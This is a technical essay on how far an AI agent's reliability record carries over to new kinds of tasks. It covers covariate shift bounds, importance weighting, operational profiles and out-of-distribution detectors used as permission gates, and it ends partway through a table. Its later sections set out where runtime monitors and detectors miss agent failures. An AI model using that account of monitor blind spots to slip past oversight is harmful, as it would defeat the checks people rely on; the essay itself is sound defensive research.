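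Both theorems assume covariate shift. The first also assumes that λ is small but allows a large divergence, while the second assumes that the divergence is small but allows a large λ. For most classes of practical interest, both theorems show that there are source and target distributions for which every method, with samples of any size, has a case in which it is wrong on at least half of the target inputs with probability at least one half.

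One of their examples can be restated in terms of an agent's tasks. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each task, and the possible values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The record contains only tasks with odd-numbered values (0.01, 0.03, ...), and the agent succeeded at all of them. The new tasks have only even-numbered values, and the agent will fail them all. *H* contains the rules that predict one outcome below some cutoff and the other above it.

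Covariate shift holds, because each task has a fixed outcome and only the mix of tasks has changed. The divergence is tiny, because the old and new tasks are interleaved and no pair of cutoffs can separate them. But no single cutoff predicts the outcomes of both old and new tasks well, so λ is about 0.99. Successes at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 give no reason to predict failure at 0.02 and 0.04. The smoothness bound does not help either. The Wasserstein distance is only about 0.01, but neighbouring tasks have opposite outcomes, so *L* is 100 and the bound allows the failure rate to rise from 0 to 100%.

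Nobody expects an agent's failures to alternate like this, but the example shows that the record and the descriptions of new tasks can't rule out such patterns by themselves, so something else has to. Kouw and Loog similarly conclude in their review that each guarantee depends on a condition that one has to assume in practice, so every method fails on some problem.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, put a number on the difficulty in a case that looks very easy. Translated to agents, there are *N* possible tasks, and the team already knows that the agent will either succeed at all the new tasks it might receive or fail them all. The divergence is zero, and every group of tasks appears in the record at least half as often as among the new tasks. Even so, a method that works for every such problem needs a combined number of recorded and new tasks of at least

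√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) *N*),

where ε and δ are again the permitted error and the permitted chance of exceeding it. For a billion possible tasks, with both at 10%, this is about 24,500. Roughly speaking, the method learns something only when the same task turns up in both samples.

Running just one of the new tasks and checking the result would answer the team's question. According to Ben-David and Urner, most of the large sample can, in some settings, consist of unlabelled new tasks, which are usually much easier to collect than outcomes.

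### How many new outcomes outweigh the record?

Once the team has outcomes for some new tasks, it can ask how much weight the old ones should keep. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse a method that learns a rule by minimising a weighted average of its errors on the source and target examples. Old outcomes are plentiful but may mislead, and new ones are relevant but scarce. The weighting that minimises their error bound depends on *A*, which combines half the divergence, λ and the sampling allowance. When the number of target outcomes reaches about

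*V* / *A*²,

the best weight for the source data is zero, and including it makes the bound worse.

For linear rules on two features, *V* is 3. If *A* is 0.8, five outcomes from the new domain are enough to make the old record not worth using. If *A* is 0.1, it takes 300. A distant record therefore loses its value quickly once direct evidence is available. But the threshold only compares two sources of evidence, and a rule learned from five migrations may still be poor. Even if all five migrations succeeded, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 45%.

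### Estimating accuracy when nobody has checked the answers

Running an agent on new tasks is sometimes easy, but checking whether it succeeded takes a lot of work. For example, the team could run 50 migrations on copies of its database overnight, but an engineer might need an hour to check each one. Two methods estimate the success rate from unchecked runs. They produce a single figure, whereas the bounds give a worst case.

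*Average thresholded confidence* estimates the failure rate on unchecked runs from the agent's confidence scores. The team sets a threshold so that the share of recorded runs scoring below it equals the recorded failure rate. With 6 failures in 600 runs, 6 runs would score below the threshold. The share of unchecked runs that score below the same threshold is the estimated failure rate. If 9 of the 50 migrations do, the estimate is 18%.

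The 6 runs below the threshold don't have to be the 6 that failed, because the method only needs the two counts to match. It assumes that the counts will also match on the new tasks. If an agent deletes customer data and reports 95% confidence, it breaks this assumption, and the estimated failure rate will be too low. Rabanser and colleagues' results on agents' confidence are a reason for caution about this assumption. With only 6 failures in the record, a small change in the confidence of a few runs would also move the threshold considerably.

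*Agreement-on-the-line* compares several agents instead. For some collections of models, accuracy in one domain plotted against accuracy in another falls close to a straight line. The method assumes that the rate at which pairs of models agree follows the same line. Since measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, one can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate an agent's accuracy on new tasks from its known accuracy on old ones. The fit usually uses a transformed scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%.

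Suppose that, on an ordinary scale, pairs of agents that agree on 90% of the old tasks agree on 60% of the new ones, and pairs that agree on 95% of the old tasks agree on 70% of the new ones. Each extra point of agreement on old tasks then corresponds to two extra points on new tasks. Applying the same relationship to success rates, an agent that succeeds at 99% of the old tasks would succeed at an estimated 78% of the new ones.

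To use this method, the team needs several agents and a way to decide when two of them have produced the same result. That is simple for a yes-or-no answer, but two migrations may reach equivalent databases by different commands. Agents can also agree because they make the same mistake, which would make them look more reliable than they are. This is a realistic concern because Ren and colleagues found that two language models had correlated strengths and weaknesses.

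Both methods still have the problem with λ. Two sets of runs can have identical tasks, outputs, confidence scores and agreement rates and differ only in whether the outputs are correct, so any calculation from unchecked runs gives the same estimate for both. The team can reduce the risk of a wrong estimate by having an engineer check a random sample of the 50 migrations. If the engineer checks 10 and finds 5 failures, the estimate of 18% is probably too low. Checking 10 migrations takes about ten hours, compared with fifty for all of them.

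## How far does a record stretch when the mix of tasks changes?

New runs are the surest evidence about a new kind of task, but sometimes the new work contains only familiar kinds in different proportions. Suppose the invented team has finished most of its dependency updates and expects its next queue to be 20% dependency updates, 20% test repairs and 60% configuration changes. The 600 runs cover all three kinds, but the overall failure rate of 1% comes from a queue in which three quarters of the tasks were dependency updates.

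Software engineers describe such a mix with an *operational profile*, a complete list of the kinds of use and the probability of each. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) set out a systematic way to determine one so that engineers could allocate development and testing effort according to use. In Musa's (1999) example of a telephone product called Fone Follower, the probability is 0.15 for fax calls and 0.18 for answered voice calls that don't involve a pager.

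The profile matters because a fault causes failures only when someone's use triggers it, so two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

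### Reweighting the 600 runs

Let *pᵢ* be the share of kind *i* in the record, *qᵢ* its share in the new queue, and *rᵢ* the agent's chance of failing a task of that kind. The failure rate on the record is Σ *pᵢrᵢ*. If each *rᵢ* stays the same, the failure rate on the new queue is

R(*Q*) = Σ *qᵢrᵢ* = Σ (*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*) *pᵢrᵢ*.

The second form shows that the team can reuse the old runs if it gives each one the weight *qᵢ*/*pᵢ*. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*.

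| Kind of task | Share of record | Share of new queue | Weight | Observed failure rate | Contribution to new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency updates | 75% | 20% | 0.27 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Test repairs | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Configuration changes | 5% | 60% | 12 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 1.0% | 4.4% |

The expected failure rate has more than quadrupled. If failures are independent, the agent's chance of completing 20 tasks in a row falls from about 82% to 40%.

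Nearly all of the new estimate comes from the 2 failures in 30 configuration changes. The 95% confidence interval for their failure rate runs from 0.8% to 22%, so they could contribute anything from 0.5 to 13 percentage points to the estimate. Weighting the upper limit for each of the three kinds of task by its new share gives an overall failure rate of about 15%. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the team can be at least 92.5% confident that none of the three is too low.

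A common summary of this loss of precision is the *effective sample size*,

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²,

where *w* is the weight of a run and both sums cover all runs. Here the weights add up to 600 and their squares to 4,472, so the effective sample size is about 80. Roughly speaking, the reweighted record is as informative as 80 runs from the new mix. Even this is somewhat generous, because the formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in every kind. Configuration changes vary most and have the largest weights, so the actual precision is closer to that of 56 runs.

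The same correction works for tests deliberately chosen to be hard. As Zhao explains, testers can run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in real use and then give those cases less weight, provided they know the real frequency.

If tasks aren't already sorted into kinds, the weights have to be estimated too. Kouw and Loog describe two simple ways to do this. One is to train a classifier to tell recorded tasks from new ones and turn its probabilities into weights. The other is to match each new task to the nearest recorded task, then weight each recorded task by the number of new tasks matched to it. They warn that estimated weights can vary greatly, in which case a few recorded tasks dominate the result.

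### The largest-ratio bound

A cruder calculation gives a bound without using the failure rates of the separate kinds. If *M* is the largest of the weights *qᵢ*/*pᵢ*, replacing every weight by *M* can only increase the sum, so

R(*Q*) ≤ *M* · R(*P*).

For the team, *M* is 12 and the bound is 12 × 1% = 12%. The failure rate reaches this bound when every failure falls in the kind with the largest weight. If all 6 failures had been configuration changes, the agent would have failed 20% of the 30 it attempted. Configuration changes make up 60% of the new mix, so the overall failure rate would be 60% × 20% = 12%. The bound is therefore useful when a log records the total number of failures but not the kind of task each one occurred in.

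The largest-ratio bound is much lower than the total variation bound, which would allow a failure rate of 56% for the same change of mix. It can be lower because it accounts for how rarely the agent failed. If the agent failed on 1% of tasks overall, it can't have failed on more than 20% of a kind of task that made up 5% of the record.

But the 1% is an estimate, and its upper confidence limit of 2.2% raises the bound to 26%. That is higher than the 15% from the kind-by-kind calculation, so the kind-by-kind calculation is more useful to a team that has logged the kinds of task. The new shares are also uncertain. If the team's forecast comes from 20 early requests, 12 of them configuration changes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of configuration changes runs from 36% to 81%. The largest ratio could then be from about 7 to 16.

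### A record without failures

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with protection systems, which shut a reactor down when a measurement such as temperature leaves its safe range. They test the software on simulated emergencies, but the frequencies of real emergencies may differ from those in the test. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive a bound for this case. They assume that:

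- the classes of demand do not overlap;
- the tests are independent, and the testers notice every failure;
- no test fails;
- the chance of failure within each class is the same in the new use as in the tests.

If the record has *nᵢ* tests of class *i*, the probability that all of them succeed is Π (1 − *rᵢ*)^*nᵢ*, which is at most exp(−Σ *nᵢrᵢ*). At 95% confidence, we can rule out any set of failure rates that gives a spotless record a probability below 5%. The remaining sets all satisfy

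Σ *nᵢrᵢ* ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.

The worst case puts this whole allowance of 3 into the class with the fewest tests relative to its new share. The failure rate on the new mix is therefore at most

3 · max(*qᵢ*/*nᵢ*).

With an unchanged mix, this is the rule of three. With a new mix, the limit rises by the factor *M*.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, but only 6 of the tests belong to the rarest class. If the mix of demands stays the same, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the rarest class instead grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, at the expense of the most common one, its share becomes 51 times larger. This is the largest increase of any class, and it raises the limit to 5.1%. An exact numerical solution gives 4.0%. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret the change as a loss of relevant tests, in which only 3,000/51, or about 59, still count,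 including all 6 from the rarest class.

The remedy is to add tests for the classes that have few. With 300 extra successful tests of the rarest class, the limit for the new mix is 0.22%. With 300 extra in every class, the original 0.1% holds as long as no class's share changes by more than 10 percentage points.

If all 600 of the invented team's runs had succeeded, dividing by the ratio of 12 would leave 50 relevant runs and an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate. Another 60 successful configuration changes would raise the number of relevant runs to 150 and lower the limit to 2%, while another 600 dependency updates would change neither figure.

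Putting the effective sample size of 80 into the rule of three gives a limit of 3.7%, which is too low. Effective sample size describes the precision of an average, while the limit has to allow for all the undetected failures being in one class. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an earlier formula by Ehrenberger that amounts to this calculation. In the 3,000-test example, the formula as printed gives about 0.6%, although they report 0.2%. Both are far below the exact limit of 4.0%.

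The team's record contains failures, so the team can't use this bound. In the nuclear setting, engineers who observe a failure correct the software and restart the tests. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that this isn't possible with a neural network, because nobody can find and fix the place where it went wrong. Some failures will always remain, so testers can only estimate how often they occur.

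### Tasks with no runs in the record

The record contains no database migrations, so any migration in the new queue makes the largest ratio infinite, and the largest-ratio bound no longer sets a limit. Importance weighting also fails, but the failure is harder to notice. A program that averages over the recorded runs has no migrations to weight, so it may leave them out and still return a plausible number.

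Filing migrations under configuration changes hides the problem without solving it. Suppose migrations make up 10 of the 60 percentage points filed as configuration changes in the new queue. The estimate stays at 4.4% and the bound at 12%, because the table shows only configuration changes. But if the agent fails every migration and handles everything else as before, its failure rate will be about 14%, above the bound. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that tasks filed under the same kind have the same average chance of failure in the new queue as in the record.

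Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be equal throughout each one. His example is an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, and one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. With about three dogs for every four cats, as in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Weighting by species gives both testers the same figure, but if the system recognises brown dogs more often than black ones, they also have to weight by colour. Wiesbrock concedes that dividing classes this way systematically is hardly possible, but argues that even a rough model of use is better than none.

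Finer classes also contain fewer runs. If the team divided its record into 40 equal kinds, each would have 15 runs, and even a kind with no failures would have an upper limit of about 18% on its failure rate. Weighting by nearest task avoids the choice of classes, but it can hide a gap in the record because every migration has a nearest recorded task, however different the two are.

Another way to find such gaps is to classify tasks by the parts of the system they use. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) rescales a reliability bound according to how often each segment of a program's code runs. The hypothetical team could try something similar with tool calls. Because the agent has never connected to the live database, the ratio for that tool is infinite however the team classifies a migration. Tool calls can't reveal gaps in what the language model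 can do, because every request runs through the same network.

A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate for one kind of task. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that may miss a person on the tracks in at most 1 in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin in 1 in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in 2 in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about the permitted rate, but the rate for people with dark skin is twice that. A permission gate that can recognise the kind of task should therefore use the failure rate for that kind. A single configuration change doesn't become riskier when the queue contains more of them. The reweighted average is more useful for deciding whether to give the agent the whole queue, or how many failures to plan for.

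### Operational profiles for language models

Several recent papers try to give language models an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as its probability of completing a specified number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. According to Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. An equal mix would give 73%, and a nine-to-one mix favouring the first would give 87%.

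These profiles were illustrative rather than measured from real use. The method also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say agents can violate this assumption, because memory and tool use may make the outcome of one task depend on earlier ones.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a system that reads official web pages about chemicals and extracts the listed hazard statements. The researchers ran three models ten times on each of nine substances. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, and the estimates of its failure rate ranged from 0.05% to 3.6%, depending on the prior assumptions. But ten runs on the same page provide little evidence about a tenth substance. When the researchers counted each substance as a single observation, the upper end of the range rose from 3.6% to 34%.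 The invented team could also be overcounting its evidence if its 30 configuration changes were repeated edits to a few files.

Uncertainty about the profile mattered less in this study. The researchers assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with only one hazard statement. Allowing this share to vary from 5% to 35% widened the range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points for a majority vote of the three models. This result depends on the chosen interval and a small, hand-picked set of substances.

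The classes Tunctürk and colleagues used would also be unusable in a permission gate, because the number of hazard statements is known only once someone has the correct answer. They suggest sorting real requests by something visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule. The team using the agent also needs classes it can recognise from a request before the agent starts work.

Even a well-chosen class can hide differences in how people phrase the same task. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If a new group of users prefers a format that the model handles badly, failures can rise even though the share of each kind of task stays the same. Zhao therefore proposes adding to the profile how often each format and wording occurs, but presents this as a research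 programme that still needs validation.

### Proven in use

Safety engineers have a formal way to argue that a component's good record should count elsewhere. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, they can argue that a component is *proven in use* because it has a long enough history of service. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the software binary and the processor chip must be exactly the same as before, and the history must cover long-term use, for example a year or more. The failure rate and the number of operations must also meet quantitative criteria.

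The standard also includes a simple statistical model for evaluating software. For systems that rarely have to act, the model assumes that test demands have the same distribution as demands in operation. It makes assumptions about independence and failure detection like those in Bishop and Povyakalo's list, and requires more than 100 tests without a failure.

One objection to the proven-in-use argument is that it is needed most when its assumptions are least secure. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains that engineers turn to it when they want to use an existing product in a different environment from the one it was developed for. That is also when the mix of demands is likely to change. The paper adds that most earlier approaches treated demands like draws from an urn, which led to very restrictive requirements. The largest-ratio bound relaxes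 the requirement that the two mixes match, but it still requires tests of every kind of demand that the new environment will produce.

The amount of evidence needed is another obstacle. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) estimates that supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence would take between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. This estimate assumes the tests are independent, and the paper derives a way to check how far confidence falls when an assessor doubts that assumption.

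For AI agents, the requirement of identical software may be the hardest to meet. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* notes that this requirement is an obstacle to improving a component by retraining it. A customer may not know when the software has changed. Tunctürk and colleagues, for example, requested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash by their general names without specifying a dated version. Zhao's list of what belongs to the assessed system also includes the system prompt, document retrieval, filters and request routing.

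Read strictly, the rule would reset the invented team's count to zero after any model update, even for the 450 dependency updates. Zhao suggests that a reliability claim should name the version it covers and list in advance the changes that require a new assessment, with light monitoring between full rounds of testing. For a change not on that list, the team would then need evidence that the failure rates haven't changed, which it could get by rerunning a sample of old tasks of each kind on the updated agent.

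## Can out-of-distribution detectors find the tasks an agent will fail?

An engineer on the invented team read the request and noticed that the team's record contains no database migrations. When an agent receives thousands of requests, the team needs software to find such gaps. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* is a rule that flags inputs unlikely to come from a reference distribution, which here is the record distribution. A permission gate could send every flagged task to a person. How much this helps depends on how accurately the detector flags unfamiliar tasks, and on how often those are the tasks the agent fails.

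### Four scores for unfamiliarity

Most detectors score each input and flag those that score above a threshold. Researchers developed the best-known scores for image classifiers. The team could apply them to requests by training a small classifier to sort requests into dependency updates, test repairs and configuration changes. For a request *x*, the classifier computes a vector of features *e*(*x*) and uses it to compute one number for each kind of request, called the *logits* *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃. In each formula below, a higher score means a less familiar request.

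The simplest score uses the *maximum softmax probability*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the score is

1 − max *p*_c, where *p*_c = exp(*z*_c) / Σ exp(*z*_j).

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 0.94, so the score is 0.06. The classifier must divide its probability among the three kinds it knows, so a migration that reads like a configuration change will also get a low score.

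The *energy* score keeps some information that the softmax discards:

E(*x*) = −ln Σ exp(*z*_c).

Logits of 10, 7 and 6 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, but their energy is −10.1 instead of −4.1. An input that produces small logits for every kind therefore looks less familiar, even if one logit is much larger than the rest.

The *Mahalanobis distance* ignores the logits and measures how far the features are from the average features of the nearest kind. If μ_c is the average for kind *c* and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the squared distance is

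min_c (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c).

Suppose the length of a request and the number of files it names have a correlation of 0.9. A request that is one standard deviation above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1 from the average. For an equally long request that is one standard deviation below average in the number of files it names, the figure is 20. In ordinary distance, the two requests are equally far from the average.

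The last score is the *distance to the k-th neighbour*,

D_k(*x*) = ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*_(*k*)‖,

where *e*_(*k*) is the *k*-th closest feature vector in the record. It makes no assumption about the shape of the record in feature space. With *k* = 1, a single odd task in the record is enough to make similar requests look familiar. With *k* = 5, it takes five.

### Setting the threshold

The team can set the threshold from the record without knowing what unfamiliar tasks look like. If it is willing to refer 5% of familiar tasks, it scores all 600 recorded tasks and sets the threshold so that 30 of them score above it. The team must score each recorded task against only the others, because a task's distance to itself is zero.

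The *conformal novelty test* makes this procedure exact. The team fits the score on one part of the record and sets aside *n* other tasks for comparison. The p-value of a new task is

*p* = (1 + number of set-aside tasks with a score at least as high) / (*n* + 1),

and the test flags the task if *p* is at most α. Suppose the team sets aside 300 tasks and 2 of them score at least as high as the migration. Then *p* = 3/301, or about 1%, and the test flags the migration at α = 5%.

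If the new task comes from the same distribution as the set-aside tasks, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. With *n* = 300, a p-value of 5% or less requires a place in the top 15 of 301, which has a probability of just under 5%. This holds for any score, although a poor one will miss more unfamiliar tasks. A small comparison set limits how strict the test can be. With 30 tasks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/31, or 3.2%, so a test at the 1% level never flags anything.

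The guarantee covers false alarms on familiar tasks, averaged over the records the team might have collected. It doesn't cover failures, because the p-values don't depend on whether the agent succeeded at the recorded tasks. At α = 5%, the test will flag about 50 of 1,000 familiar tasks. If the agent fails 1% of familiar tasks and the flags are unrelated to failure, it would have completed nearly all of those 50.

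### Familiar failures and unfamiliar successes

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar task would make both kinds of error that a permission gate can make.

| | Agent would succeed | Agent would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | Correctly permitted | False permit |
| Unfamiliar task | False referral | Correctly referred |

A false permit might be a routine dependency update in which the new library version drops a function the project needs. A false referral might be the team's first request for release notes, which the agent would have written without trouble.

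How often each case occurs depends on the agent. Suppose the next 1,000 tasks include 100 migrations and 900 familiar tasks, and the agent would fail 1% of the familiar ones. The detector refers all the migrations and nothing else.

| Failure rate on migrations | Failures referred | Failures permitted | Successes referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 70 |
| 2% | 2 | 9 | 98 |

*Recall* is the share of failures that a detector flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged tasks that are failures. In the first row, recall is 77% and precision 30%. In the second, they are 18% and 2%, with the same tasks and the same perfect detector. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar tasks and *r*_u and *r*_f are the failure rates on unfamiliar and familiar tasks, the recall of a perfect novelty detector is

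*u r*_u / (*u r*_u + (1 − *u*) *r*_f),

and its precision is simply *r*_u.

### What a perfect detector misses

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have been testing detectors on the wrong task. The paper calls an input *out-of-model-scope* if the model gets it wrong, and *out-of-distribution* if it doesn't come from the distribution of the training data. Replacing the model with another trained on the same data can change which inputs are out-of-model-scope, but not which are out-of-distribution.

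It is also hard to define when an input is out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, in three steps. A neural network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. It is unclear at which step the images leave the original distribution, but we can check whether the network classified each image correctly without deciding that. A detector that rejected all images from the first step onward would throw away mostly correct answers.

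Their experiments paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained *adversarial attacks*, which are small deliberate changes meant to make a network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. The researchers first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known origin of each image. Even for new classes, its median recall for the network's errors was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of the errors. The missed errors were all on familiar images. Recall was lower for altered images and attacks, and precision also fell because the network often classified such images correctly.

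New classes are the most favourable case for novelty detection because a classifier can't be right about a class that isn't among its possible answers, whereas an agent can succeed at a new kind of task. Recall also depends on how many test images are new. By the formula above, if half of them are new and the network errs on 7.5% of the familiar ones, recall is 93%. If only 1% are new, as might happen in ordinary use, recall falls to 12%.

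Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors, including the maximum softmax probability, energy and the Mahalanobis distance. The detectors ranked differently for finding unfamiliar images than for finding errors. For example, Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the boxes that enclose the training data, had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images. The comparison used the best threshold for each scenario, which a user wouldn't know in advance.

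They also found that leaving misclassified training images out of the detector's fitting data raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a detector fitted to all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of safe inputs. The invented team could similarly fit its detector to the 594 successful runs and leave out the 6 failures.

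### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested novelty and error detection side by side. Their network draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways, used 5 others for validation, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways. Under a strict rule for how closely the box had to match the runway, the network made an error on 20.2% of the test images.

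The first of their three monitors checks whether flight conditions (the aircraft's position and angles) are within the range the system was designed for. The second detects unfamiliar images by comparing their brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. The third, a box method, examines the network's internal features. It learns only from correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. The table gives each result as a share of all test images.

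| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Flight conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected 19.1% of the test set and caught errors on 4.1% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 3.9%, so the monitor was barely better than chance at finding errors on this test set. The monitor of internal features caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half as many false alarms. All three monitors together caught about half of the errors but rejected 41% of the images.

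The 19.1% also shows how a threshold can flag a different share of images than intended. Dario and colleagues cut off the most extreme values of each property in the training images, giving 1% as an example. If they cut off 1% at each end, the monitor would flag at most 8% of the training images. That rate doesn't apply to the test images because they show other runways.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test images with noise, fog, blur or excess brightness. With the heaviest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected all of these failures, while the internal monitor caught failures on only 4.7% of images. But with the lightest noise, the unfamiliar-image monitor still rejected practically everything, including the 68% of images that the network handled correctly. It also missed most errors under moderate frosted blur,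 which apparently changed the four properties too little. They conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical systems.

### How well do the scores recognise novelty?

The link between novelty and failure is useful only if a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scores often fail to recognise them. Logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Feature-based scores measure whether the input's features are unusual, but a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its training classes.

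For example, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The features that distinguish cats from vehicles fit dogs just as well, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The team's request classifier has the same weakness. It can sort requests into its three kinds without learning whether a change can be undone, so its features may not capture what makes a migration new.

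Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, scores based on logits (the networks' raw outputs for each class) also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The scores also wrongly rejected some familiar images that contained several objects, because the networks were unsure which object to name.

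A test on language gave worse results. The researchers gave a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither sentence pairs from two other collections. At the same 95% setting, it accepted more than 92% of the pairs from one and more than 95% from the other. These misses don't necessarily matter to a gate, because the second collection uses the same three answers and the model could well be right about those pairs. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether a model should cope with a change or flag it. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%.

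Detection also has limits that no choice of score can remove. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study detectors that learn only from familiar examples. They call detection *learnable* if, given enough of these examples, some single method gets as close as desired to the best rule in its class for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

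If familiar and new tasks can come from any pair of distributions, detection isn't learnable for any useful class of rules. The difficulty arises when the distributions overlap. For example, "rename the email column" could be a familiar configuration change or part of a new migration. The best rule for this request depends on how common migrations are, which can't be learned from the record.

Detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of rules that have a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and include rules that accept infinitely many inputs. Their 2024 extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves similar results for ranking by AUROC, so avoiding a fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem. Both versions also give conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the number of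 possible inputs is finite and the rules come from a suitable neural network.

The impossibility results assume that the method must work for every unfamiliar distribution in a very broad set. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is learnable for a narrower set, in which every unfamiliar task is more than τ away from every familiar one. The paper's general procedure accepts only inputs that can't be unfamiliar given the examples so far. Under the gap assumption, it accepts a new task exactly when the task is within τ of a recorded one, which is the neighbour score with *k* = 1.

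The team would have to know τ, and the gap would have to exist in the detector's features. In the earlier text-distance example, renaming a column in the test database is 0.01 away from renaming it in the live one. Separating the two requests would require a τ below 0.01, which would also make the detector flag most familiar requests until the record became very dense. Even a correct flag would show only that the request is new, not that the agent will fail at it.

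### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

For an image classifier, the natural reference distribution is its training data. For an agent, comparing a new task with the language model's training data is rarely possible or useful, because the data are so broad and developers disclose so little about them. For example, the model was probably trained on thousands of database migrations from public code, but the team can't infer from this whether the agent can carry one out on the team's live database with the tools it has been given. The useful reference set is the agent's reliability record, because it contains attempts by this agent in this environment.

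The logit-based scores are also harder to interpret. A language model's softmax gives probabilities for the next piece of text, which can be low because several wordings would work equally well, or high for a fluent command that deletes the wrong table.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use successful runs as the reference for a detector based on the model's internal *activations*, the numbers its network computes while processing text. They record the activations just before each step of a run. If *h* is this vector, with *d* numbers, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations over successful runs, the score of a step is

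‖(*h* − μ)/σ‖ / √*d*.

A run's score is the score of its most unusual step. The detector flags a run if the run's score exceeds the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of successful runs. The main results use α = 10%.

The main test used 660 runs of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. AUROC measures how well each signal separates failed from successful runs.

| Signal | AUROC |
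|---|---|
| Distance of internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of transcript's text embedding | 0.551 |
| Language-model judge's probability of failure | 0.433 |

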